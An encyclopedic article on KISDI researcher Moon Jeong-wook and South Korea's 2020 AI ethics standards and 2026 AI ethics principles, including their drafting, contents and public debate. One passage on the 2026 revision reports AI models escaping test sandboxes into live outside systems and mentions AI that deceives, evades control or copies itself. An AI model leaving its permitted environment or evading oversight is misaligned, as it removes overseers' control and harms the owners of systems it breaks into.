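# Moon Jeong-wook (문정욱), AI ethics policy researcher at the Korea Information Society Development Institute

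## Education, posts and present role at KISDI

Moon Jeong-wook (문정욱) heads the AI Policy Research Division at the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI, 정보통신정책연구원), a government-funded institute in South Korea that researches information and communications policy. The news outlet Digital Today gives this title in its report on the launch of a forum on AI social policy, where Moon presented the operating plan. The launch can be dated to about 2026 because it opened with a film marking ten years since the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

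Most of what is on record about Moon concerns AI ethics, particularly the national AI Ethics Standards of December 2020 (the 2020 Standards) and the accompanying self-checklist of questions that organisations use to check their own AI work.

### KISDI and the ministries

KISDI does some of its research in its own name and much of it with a ministry or regulator. The eight entries from 2024 and 2025 in *Policy Work*, one researcher's online list of KISDI publications, give a fair idea of the mix. KISDI issued five of them with the Ministry of Science and ICT, including a strategy for AI and digital change up to 2035 and an edition of the self-checklist. It issued one, a survey of users of AI-based and other "intelligent" services, with the Korea Media and Communications Commission, the media regulator. It issued the other two alone. One used experimental economics to estimate the social welfare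 from ten digital services, and the other studied inclusion in the AI era.

The joint imprint doesn't show who wrote the text, which makes it hard to trace one person's work. The ministry and KISDI also presented a draft of the Korea AI Ethics Principles (the 2026 Principles) in Seoul on 14 August 2026, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026).

A KISDI researcher has a rank, such as research fellow (연구위원), and may also head a unit, called a centre, office or division in English. All of Moon's known titles are for heading a unit, and they appear without Moon's rank as a researcher. The publicly visible part of the job is mainly explaining the institute's work to officials, companies and other researchers.

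### Spellings, and another Dr. Moon

Digital Today prints the name in Korean script. English-language articles from the newspaper Asia Economy spell it "Moon Jung-wook", and a Microsoft white paper spells it "Moon Jung Wook". South Korea's official romanisation writes 정 as "jeong" and 중 as "jung", but many people with 정 in their names spell it "Jung". The English spellings alone therefore do not establish the Korean name, but the shared institute and subject are almost enough to establish it.

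The bigger risk is confusing Moon Jeong-wook with Moon A-ram (문아람), who also works on AI ethics at KISDI. *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 '준비도 평가'* (Lee, 2024), an issue brief on how ready South Korea is to carry out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, lists Moon A-ram as a research fellow in KISDI's digital society strategy office in June 2024. Both have presented the self-checklist, Moon A-ram at a public seminar in November 2021 (covered in Asia Economy's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*) and Moon Jeong-wook at a vice minister's meeting in May 2023. A mention of "Dr. Moon of KISDI" next to the checklist could therefore mean either of them.

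### Education and career

The white paper calls Moon "Dr.", the only sign of a doctorate. The white paper and the articles that name Moon don't give the university, field or year of the degree, or say when Moon joined KISDI. They also don't mention a seat on any government committee or name any research report by Moon, on AI ethics or anything else.

Moon's earliest recorded post was at the Intelligent Information Society Policy Center, which the Korea Communications Commission, then the broadcasting regulator, set up inside KISDI. Kim reported the commission's announcement on 2 January 2020 in *A Dedicated Organization for User Protection Policy in the Intelligent Information Age*. The commission wanted a long-term policy for protecting users as AI and related technologies spread, and it gave the centre two divisions. The first was to forecast social and ethical problems, survey a panel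 of users on how their views of these services changed, study foreign laws and propose new rules to the government. The second was to bring users, businesses and experts together to work out how to apply the 2019 principles for a "user-centered intelligent information society", and to hold an international conference every year. Choi Seong-ho, who directed user policy at the commission, compared the centre to the data ethics body that Britain had recently founded.

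Kim's article names no director, so Moon may have led the centre from the start or taken over during its first year. Koo's *Seeking Human-Centered AI*, published in Asia Economy on 31 January 2021, gave Moon's title as director of the centre. It also announced that Moon would speak on 2 February about the contents of the 2020 Standards and the tasks for the year ahead, at an event hosted by the science ministry and KISDI. The regulator had set up the centre for its own purposes, but a year later the centre's director was due to explain a science ministry document.

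Moon's title in May 2023 is less clear. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics* reports that "Moon Jung-wook, Director of KISDI" introduced the self-checklist to the second vice minister of science. Moon most likely still headed a unit at KISDI, possibly the same centre, rather than the whole institute. The English version seems to have dropped the names of everyone's units, since it also mentions a "Director of TTA", the Telecommunications Technology Association, and a "Director of the Ministry of Science and ICT", who was plainly not running the ministry.

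Moon then took over the AI Policy Research Division, but the date and the division's relation to the older centre are unknown. Moon may have changed jobs, or KISDI may have reorganised and renamed the centre while Moon remained its director.

Moon spoke as division head at the launch of the forum, which has 42 members from universities, industry, civic groups and the public sector. Its chair is Lee Sang-wook, the Hanyang University philosopher who also wrote the UNESCO brief. According to Digital Today, three subcommittees will deal with technology and norms, co-prosperity and innovation, and society and trust. The forum will set each subcommittee's agenda, gather opinions from the National Assembly, ministries and the public, and propose policy responses. Moon presented the operating plan, which is normally the organiser's job. This suggests that KISDI helps run the forum, but it doesn't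 show that Moon is one of the 42 members.

### The 2024 white paper

Moon's name also appears in Microsoft's *A Blueprint for Mutual Prosperity through AI Governance in Korea*, an April 2024 white paper. Microsoft calls it a "positioning paper" and developed it with the National Information Society Agency, a South Korean public body.

The paper starts from the Digital Bill of Rights, a government charter of values for digital society, and groups its five principles under three headings: "responsible AI" (safety and trust, freedom to innovate), "inclusive AI" (digital rights, fair access) and "sustainable AI" (the well-being of humankind). Microsoft argues that its own principles closely match the charter. The paper supports South Korea's approach until then of fitting AI governance into existing rules and relying on voluntary guidelines. The country has since passed a framework law, the AI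 Basic Act. The foreword, which mentions the upcoming AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, calls for governments and companies to develop consistent safety standards across borders, invest more in testing highly capable models, and adopt policies for managing their risks.

Microsoft is making its case to a government whose market it wants to serve. In the foreword, Cho describes large-scale cloud infrastructure, which Microsoft sells, as the foundation of the country's AI transformation, and an appendix presents the company's own practices as a model.

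In the paper's acknowledgments, Microsoft thanks "Dr. Moon Jung Wook" of KISDI for support, along with Lee Kang-hae of the Telecommunications Technology Association and Lim Yong of the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative. All three were reasonable people to consult about South Korea's voluntary AI rules in early 2024. At the meeting in May 2023, Moon had presented the self-checklist and Lee a technical guide for AI developers, while Naver had presented an ethics code that it wrote with the Seoul National University group. "Support" could mean an interview, comments on a draft or a few documents sent by email, so the acknowledgment does not show what Moon contributed or whether Moon agreed with the paper's argument.

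## The 2020 AI ethics standards and the work that followed

In November 2019, the Korea Communications Commission and KISDI published the AI ethics principles that Moon's centre was to help apply. The voluntary rules that Microsoft praised in its white paper date back to these principles. The science ministry issued the 2020 Standards a year later, also in partnership with KISDI.

### How the ministry and KISDI made the standards

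The government had promised AI ethics standards in its national AI strategy of December 2019. The OECD had issued a recommendation on AI in May 2019, with South Korea closely involved, and the European Union, companies and research institutes were publishing their own principles. According to the science ministry's press release *사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020), a research group of specialists in AI and ethics started work in April 2020. The group compared Korean and foreign principles, related them to theories in moral philosophy and prepared a draft. The ministry spent three months collecting opinions from academics, companies and civic groups.

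The ministry and KISDI released the draft on 27 November. Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* that they would hold a public hearing on 7 December and take comments at a KISDI email address until 15 December. On 23 December they presented the finished text to the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which reported directly to the president.

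That gave the public 18 days to comment and left the ministry eight days to deal with the last comments. The names of the three principles and ten requirements stayed the same, but at least one passage seems to have changed. According to a summary the law firm Shin & Kim wrote for clients on 1 December, the draft said that the purpose and value of AI technology depended on what its user wanted to do with it. The final text describes AI as a tool that human life needs, and adds that people must also develop and use it ethically. This is better, since users can want bad things, although the draft also required AI to help people in the end. The ministry gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether it came out of the hearing.

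The press release doesn't list the members of the research group, and no source connects Moon with the drafting or the hearing. The OECD's entry for the document, *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, lists only the science ministry as the responsible body and doesn't mention KISDI.

### Three principles and ten requirements

The highest value in the 2020 Standards is "humanity" (인간성), and three principles follow from it. Under the first, human dignity, people have a worth that cannot be exchanged for a machine's, so AI must not endanger their lives or their physical or mental health. Under the second, the public good of society, AI should raise general welfare and remain accessible to people often left out of a digital society. Under the third, technology serving its purpose, AI is a tool for human life, and society should encourage its development.

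The ten requirements are more specific, and they apply from the development of an AI system through to its use.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect the rights found in democratic values and international human rights law |
| Privacy | Protect privacy at every stage and try to minimise misuse of personal data |
| Diversity | Minimise bias by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion or country; try to spread the benefits widely |
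| No harm | Never use AI in order to hurt people; try to prepare for its risks |
| Public benefit | Use AI for the common interest as well as private happiness; educate people about its good and bad effects |
| Solidarity | Maintain ties between social groups, consider future generations and let different parties take part fairly |
| Data management | Use data only for its intended purpose; control its quality and risks to minimise bias |
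| Accountability | Decide who is responsible, and separate the duties of developers, service providers and users |
| Safety | Try to prevent dangers, and to give users a way to control the system when it clearly goes wrong |
| Transparency | Try to make AI as open and explainable as the situation calls for; tell users beforehand how a service uses AI and what the risks are |

The document's wording is firmer in some places than in others. A company *must* use data only for its intended purpose, but it need only *try* to give users a way to control a faulty system. The difference has no legal effect because the whole document is a soft norm, a voluntary rule with no penalty for breaking it. The ministry calls it a moral and self-regulatory norm, as opposed to binding law.

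The requirements can also conflict, and the Standards set no fixed order of priority. Instead, the Standards recommend that the people affected, directly or indirectly, keep discussing the problem until they find a compromise. An appendix describes AI as a means to human ends but rejects the idea that only the human species matters, and it rules out treating AI as an independent person. The Standards also don't assume "strong AI", meaning a self-aware system that really thinks.

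### The transparency requirement in a chatbot

Under the transparency requirement, a company that offers a companion chatbot, which makes small talk like a friend, has to tell people in advance how the service uses AI and what could go wrong. A reasonable notice would explain that the "friend" is a program and that its replies may be false or hurtful.

The requirement doesn't specify where the notice must appear. A line in the terms of service arguably satisfies it, and so does a message on the opening screen, but a lonely teenager is far more likely to read the message. It's also unclear whether one notice is enough for somebody who talks to the chatbot every night for a year.

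Explaining the chatbot's replies is harder. Suppose a user asks why the chatbot made a crude remark. The most informative answer might be to show the training conversations that the remark resembles, but these could be other people's private messages, which the privacy requirement protects. The company could instead describe in general terms where its data came from and how it filters replies. Two honest companies could disagree about whether that's enough, and both could comply with the Standards. A list of principles probably can't avoid this, so most of the practical content has to come from somewhere else.

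### The self-checklist, the guidebook and the teaching outline

The need for that practical content became clear almost immediately. Around the turn of the year, Iruda, a companion chatbot made by the startup Scatter Lab, caused a public row over offensive replies and the use of private messages. The seminar of 2 February 2021, where Moon was due to speak, dealt with what to do next. According to Koo, Byun Soon-yong of Seoul National University of Education was to speak on ethics education, and Lee Hyun-gyu of a government technology-planning institute on technical ways to make AI trustworthy. A panel would then discuss the checklists for different groups that the ministry had promised in December.

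The government set out the wider plan on 13 May 2021 in its strategy for trustworthy AI (신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략). The strategy's list of worrying cases starts with Iruda and includes a deepfake video of Barack Obama. It attributes the risks partly to the way AI systems infer patterns from data, which makes their results hard to explain and lets them pick up bias in the data. It presents trustworthiness as a way to help put ethics into practice and make the public more willing to accept AI.

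The ministry presented drafts of three follow-up tools, each for a different kind of user, at a seminar on 23 November 2021, which Asia Economy covered.

The self-checklist is for people who plan and manage AI products. It turns the three principles and ten requirements into items they go through themselves. In the chatbot case, a planner would have to think about the notice to users before launch, when the opening screen is still easy to change. Moon A-ram presented the draft checklist.

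The development guidebook is for programmers and researchers and contains technical requirements, points to verify and methods for verifying them. Cha Soonil of the Telecommunications Technology Association presented it, and Moon Jeong-wook, listed as "Center Director Jungwook Moon", was one of six people who discussed it. Moon's known role that day therefore concerned another organisation's guide, and the report does not give the discussants' opinions of it.

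The teaching outline, which the article calls the "AI Ethics Education General Theory", sets goals, achievement standards and directions for teaching and assessment. Byun presented it with Jo Seong-eun of KISDI. It was a framework for people who write and teach courses. Separate material for elementary, middle and high schools was to follow. Moon is not listed in that session.

### The ethics forum and guidance for particular sectors

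A general checklist has the same weakness as a general principle, though to a lesser degree, because different AI products raise different problems. Many of the questions that matter for a wildfire detector, for example, will be irrelevant to a writing assistant. In February 2022 the ministry started an AI Ethics Policy Forum, which it ran with KISDI and the Telecommunications Technology Association, and companies in the forum began to write checklists for their own products.

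Scatter Lab went first, describing improvements in Iruda 2.0, a new version of its chatbot, at the second meeting on 8 June 2022. It also shared a draft checklist that it planned to follow voluntarily. Cha reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* that the members also discussed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, support for companies that want to make their AI more reliable, and the state of ethics education.

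The third meeting took place on 26 August, by which time the forum had 30 members from fields such as industry, education and law. According to Cha, in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*, Scatter Lab presented the final draft of its checklist, while Lytton Technologies presented a first draft for its AI writing tool. Alchera, which makes video recognition systems, instead reported the results of a technical reliability test on its wildfire detector. The ministry planned to turn this experience into model checklists for chatbots, crisis detection and writing, which other companies could use.

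Neither report mentions Moon. Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University, who had also discussed the self-checklist in 2021, chaired the forum for at least part of its existence. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* lists the post in Kim's biography. The article covers Kim's appointment to head South Korea's AI Safety Research Institute in November 2024.

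Moon's next documented appearance was a talk on the self-checklist at the vice minister's meeting of 11 May 2023, held at the offices of Genesis Lab in response to the spread of ChatGPT and similar systems. By then, Asia Economy reports, companies had tried the checklist on chatbots, writing tools and video services. The development guidebook had also gained versions for public services, medicine and self-driving vehicles. These versions are more demanding for developers than the self-checklist is for planners, because they cover technical requirements for a particular kind of system.

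That November, the Korea Agency for Technology and Standards, part of the industry ministry, issued a second government checklist that is easily confused with KISDI's. *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* (Lee, 2023) describes it as a list of ethical issues for developers, providers and users of AI, including issues in collecting data and designing systems. It was the first such document to be a formal national standard, but the draft of KISDI's self-checklist was two years older. KISDI and the science ministry released another edition of their own list in 2024 or 2025.

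### The case for voluntary rules, and the objections

Moon's opinion about voluntary standards and legal duties up to the end of 2025 is not known. Koo and Asia Economy give the subjects of Moon's talks but don't quote Moon. Moon explained a self-checklist to a vice minister, but that doesn't show that Moon considered self-checklists enough. The ministry made the public case for voluntary rules.

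Its main argument is about innovation. The ministry wrote in the 2020 Standards that it did not want to restrict research or put an unfair burden on companies making a legitimate profit. Cha reported that Eom Yeol, the ministry's AI policy officer, told the 2022 forum that companies' own efforts were crucial to building products the public can trust without holding back innovation. But a policy designed to stay out of the industry's way may give too little weight to the people the industry harms. Park, Cho and Lim (2024) conclude in *A Tough Balancing Act*, a history of AI governance in South Korea, that the country often put promoting AI ahead of preventing harm, at least at first. The February 2021 seminar fits this description rather well. Although it came just after the Iruda affair, part of its official purpose was to keep ethical issues from holding back the AI industry.

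The ministry also argues that soft norms are flexible because general principles can stay in place while detailed rules develop field by field, without a law having to be amended each time technology changes, which it does quickly. But general principles can also remain without detail. In November 2021, The Asia Business Daily's *Is Korea Ready to Transition into the AI Era Like This?* criticized governments, including South Korea's, for still discussing AI ethics in broad terms with little detail. It cited an index published in 2020 by the consultancy Oxford Insights, in which South Korea ranked seventh among 34 OECD countries for hardware but only 21st for how responsibly the government used AI.

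The ranking is weak evidence against the 2020 Standards because they were barely finished when that year ended, and because it measures the conduct of government, not companies. The newspaper's complaint about detail was fair at the time. The guidebook and the sector checklists partly addressed it, but they did nothing about enforcement. Companies use the checklists to assess themselves, and the Standards set no penalty for an overly generous assessment.

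Self-interest can also motivate companies to take ethics seriously. Park Yoon-kyu, the vice minister who heard Moon's presentation in 2023, said that ethics and reliability were directly linked to companies' survival. Scatter Lab's case gives this some support. After a scandal damaged its main product, the company wrote its own checklist and showed it to a forum of experts. But Scatter Lab was already under public scrutiny. A company whose system rejects job applicants for bad reasons might never face a scandal, because the applicants would have no way of finding out. A legal duty to disclose or to accept inspection would address this problem in a way that a voluntary checklist can't.

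In practice, the line between voluntary and compulsory was somewhat blurred from the start. In December 2020, the law firm Shin & Kim acknowledged that compliance was voluntary, but advised clients to treat the principles and requirements as ones AI businesses must observe, and to start preparing checklists. Law firms have a commercial reason to take new rules seriously, but a company that followed this advice would have been doing most of what the ministry wanted years before the AI Basic Act added legal duties.

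## The 2026 AI ethics principles

The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and gave South Korea binding rules on AI. Article 27 also provides for national ethics principles, and under it the science ministry and KISDI replaced the 2020 Standards with the 2026 Principles in August 2026. The Principles are still a soft norm, so following them is voluntary.

Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, defended this arrangement at a public debate on 14 August. According to 최 (2026), in the iNews24 article *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*, Kim said that even with a law in place, the country needed a minimum standard that everyone could agree on, and that the standard should change with the times.

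### Why the ministry wanted a new text

The ministry's other reason was that AI had changed a great deal since 2020. According to MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026), the ministry pointed to the spread of agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, and physical AI, which controls machines such as robots. Money Today reports that Choi Woo-seok, head of the ministry's AI safety and trust support division, said at the debate that the new principles treat AI as essential infrastructure because using it is no longer optional.

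The ministry's slides cited incidents that AI companies had disclosed themselves, which a September 2026 post on the developer forum PyTorchKR describes. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because it could find unknown software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. Between April and July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, found a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure, left their isolated environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, treated real systems as practice targets because of a configuration error.

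The final text covers this kind of case under reliability, where it states that AI should work only within its intended purpose and permitted access. The notes on safety also mention AI that deceives people, evades human control or copies itself. The 2020 Standards had left out "strong AI", but a system can break out of a test environment without being self-aware.

The slides also covered more ordinary worries, such as surveillance at work, overreliance on AI, biased recommendations, changes to jobs, and plagiarism.

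### From first draft to final text

The ministry and KISDI began the revision in December 2025, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026). On 13 March 2026, the ministry launched an expert advisory group to help with the drafting. Under the original timetable, a draft was due by mid-April and a final version by June, according to MLex's *South Korea starts drafting AI ethics principles to overhaul 2020 guidelines* (2026).

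The work ran about two months late. The ministry released a first draft in May and received 116 written comments. That draft had no separate principle of accountability, although accountability was one of the ten requirements in 2020. The second draft added this principle in response to the comments. The ministry and KISDI put the second draft up for debate in Seoul on 14 August.

The final text is dated 21 August, only a week later, which left little time to deal with objections from the debate. By then, people had had about three months to read some version of the text, far longer than in 2020. The ministry and KISDI collected a total of 153 opinions from industry, civic groups, academics and the public. The country's science and technology ministers approved the text at a meeting held in writing, and the ministry announced it on 24 August. The PyTorchKR post dates the approval to 21 August,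 while ZDNet Korea dates the meeting to the 24th.

### Moon's part

The press credits the science ministry and KISDI, as institutions, with drafting the principles. ZDNet Korea and 최 don't name Moon in their coverage of the debate, nor does Money Today in its coverage of the adoption. MLex doesn't list the members of the advisory group.

Moon heads KISDI's AI policy research division, so some involvement is plausible. The available evidence shows that KISDI worked on the text, but not whether or how much Moon contributed. A KISDI notice, the programme of the debate or a list of the advisory group's members could settle the question.

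The sources consulted also contain no statement by Moon about the 2026 Principles or the AI Basic Act. Moon presented the operating plan for the forum on AI social policy at about this time, but such a plan reveals little about Moon's opinion of either document.

### Three values and seven principles

The final text starts with three values. The first, human dignity, means that people are ends in themselves and remain in charge of their own lives. The second, the common good of society, means that AI should increase trust and shared benefits as well as improve individual lives, and that people should decide together what the common interest is. The third, the sustainability of humanity, means sharing AI's benefits with future generations and preserving the environment and society they will depend on.

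The seven principles apply these values to the whole life of an AI system, from planning to disposal.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human-centredness | Use AI to support people's judgement and creativity; try to let people intervene when necessary; guard against overreliance |
| Privacy protection | Don't use AI for unjust surveillance; process personal data only for a set purpose and only as far as necessary; support people's control over their own data |
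| Fairness and inclusiveness | Try to prevent bias that leads to unjust discrimination; try to give everyone access; try to let everyone with a stake join the discussion |
| Accountability | Try to understand and fulfil one's own role; when something goes wrong, find out who is responsible and provide real redress; accept more responsibility if one has more influence |
| Safety | Prevent harm to life, health and property; match precautions to the risk and prepare for misuse and attacks; watch for dangers to public safety and distortion of public opinion |
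| Reliability | Set a minimum level of performance and maintain it; try to keep AI within its purpose and permitted access; keep checking it during use |
| Transparency | Tell people in plain terms that AI is in use, how far, and with what limits; try to share and understand its criteria and risks |

As in 2020, some lines are worded more firmly than others. Under all three lines on fairness, people need only *try*, but the line on redress has no such qualification. Only the line on minimum performance contains the Korean for "must". None of the lines is enforceable, but these differences could matter if ministries copy the wording into sector-specific rules.

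### Suppliers, users, and government and society

The principles contain 20 sentences, and the notes list roles for each one. According to the PyTorchKR post, the roles total 126: 41 for suppliers, 36 for users, and 49 for government and society.

Suppliers are the people and organisations that plan, develop, provide, operate or manage AI. Users are those who use it or apply it in their work, so a company whose staff write emails with ChatGPT is a user. "Government and society" includes public bodies, the press, universities and civic groups. One organisation can have several roles.

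When an employer screens job applications with another company's software, the supplier should check whether the software repeatedly disadvantages a particular group, tell applicants that AI is in use, and provide the criteria and main reasons behind important decisions. It should also set up ways to request an explanation or redress. The employer should understand the criteria before relying on the results, and shouldn't shift its responsibility onto the AI. If the employer operates the system itself, it may count as a supplier too. The government should set standards for explanations and look for discrimination in fields such as employment.

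The text defines "affected persons", such as a rejected applicant, separately from users, but the notes list roles only for the other groups. The advice to ask for an explanation of a decision about oneself appears under users, which is awkward because an applicant may never have used the software. The supplier may also take trade secrets into account when deciding how much to explain. According to the notes, none of the roles creates a new duty.

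### What changed from 2020

*정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (정, 2026) reports that the ministry presents the text as a continuation of the 2020 Standards that takes account of new technology and the AI Basic Act. Two of the three old principles, human dignity and the public good, remain as values. Sustainability replaces the third, which concerned the purpose of technology. The ten requirements became seven principles. Human-centredness and reliability are new headings. Solidarity and data management no longer have their own headings, but parts of them appear under other principles.

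Press coverage focused most on users' responsibilities. The 2020 Standards already gave users duties, but without as much detail. Under the 2026 principles, users shouldn't enter other people's private conversations or photos into AI in a way that violates their privacy, and they shouldn't bypass safety features. When they share something they made with AI, they should say so if the context calls for it.

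Suppliers also have more specific guidance. For example, a company that offers a companion chatbot should now check whether its design encourages overreliance, and improve it if necessary. According to the notes on safety, an AI system that keeps giving harmful replies can also damage a person's mental health. A company could still disagree about what counts as overreliance, but it would find it harder to argue that a warning in the terms of service was enough.

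The principles also add that countries and companies with more AI resources should accept more responsibility. The text now formally ranks above other guidance, because ministries should base their ethics guidelines for particular fields on it.

The method for resolving conflicts between principles is much the same as before. The government promises to review the text regularly.

### The debate of 14 August

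Hong Yun-hee, who chairs the nonprofit Muui, told the debate that the draft did more than earlier texts to treat disabled people and minorities as citizens with rights, ZDNet Korea reports. But Hong disliked the word for inclusiveness (포용성), which can suggest that society is doing them a favour, and proposed a different word or an explicit mention of accessibility. The ministry kept the word. The final text covers access in one line under fairness and inclusiveness, but the press reports don't quote the draft, so it's unclear whether the ministry changed anything in response.

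Civic groups also asked the government to help build data about disabled people and minorities, since the market has trouble collecting it. According to the notes, AI can make more mistakes about groups that are missing from its data, but they contain no call for the government to supply the missing data.

Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, wanted people affected by AI to be notified, take part in decisions, and be able to object and get redress. Lee also called for companies to have independent internal audits of their AI's social effects. The final text covers notice, participation and redress, and the notes mention objecting to a decision or asking for a review, but not internal audits. More fundamentally, a soft norm can't give anyone a legal right to object. If the employer in the example ignores a complaint, the applicant has to look to the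 law for help.

Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the internet company Kakao, welcomed a national standard but urged caution about including the disclosure of training data under transparency. Lawmakers had not yet settled that question, which involves copyright, trade secrets and competitiveness, and Kim feared that the principles could influence the legislation, according to Money Today. In the final text, the transparency principle doesn't mention training data. Under the notes, suppliers that use copyrighted or otherwise protected material should provide "necessary" information, such as where it came from and how they used it, but that term leaves them a lot of discretion.

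Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association spoke for small companies, which can rarely afford staff who work only on AI ethics. These companies mostly ask whether the rules apply to their service and how the rules would affect it. Kim wanted a detailed commentary that they could follow and an online channel for questions. The ministry was planning a commentary, but the reports of the debate don't mention a reply about the online channel.

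The officials generally answered that the principles are a soft norm. Lee Jin-su, an AI policy official at the ministry, contrasted them with law, which is a "hard" norm, and said the principles concern everyone rather than particular companies. Choi said there would be no need for more regulation if people followed the principles properly.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because it implies that more regulation could follow if people don't. Lee Ju-hee, a National Assembly member, said at the same event that legislation would support the principles and that how people applied them would be monitored. Kakao's concern was therefore reasonable, even though the text imposes no duty. Cho (2026), in *AI Ethics and the 'Free Lunch'*, gives the same reason for the industry's wariness but considers the Korean standards softer than they may seem.

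After the announcement, experts told Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, that the principles were closer to a broad declaration of values than to enforceable rules, and that their effect would depend on what happened in each sector. *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026), a Financial News editorial, supported the effort but warned against stifling innovation. The experts have the stronger case for now, because a voluntary text so open to interpretation is unlikely to stop anyone from building a product, though the editorial's warning would apply better to a later law.

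### Follow-up

At the debate, the government promised a commentary with examples in the second half of 2026, a self-checklist for companies, and ethics education for schools. By 24 August the plan included separate checklists for different sectors and teaching materials for different groups. None of this had appeared by then, and the sources consulted don't show whether any of it has appeared since. A wait would not be unusual, since the ministry took 11 months after the 2020 Standards to present a draft self-checklist.

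The National Research Foundation, a public agency that funds research, has already used the national principles. On 7 September 2026, within two weeks of their announcement and without waiting for the commentary, it adopted seven principles of its own for developing and using AI, which it will apply to research administration. In writing them, it respected the three national values and drew on the seven national principles, according to 박 (2026), in *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시*. However, a public agency has more reason than a private company to follow a government text.
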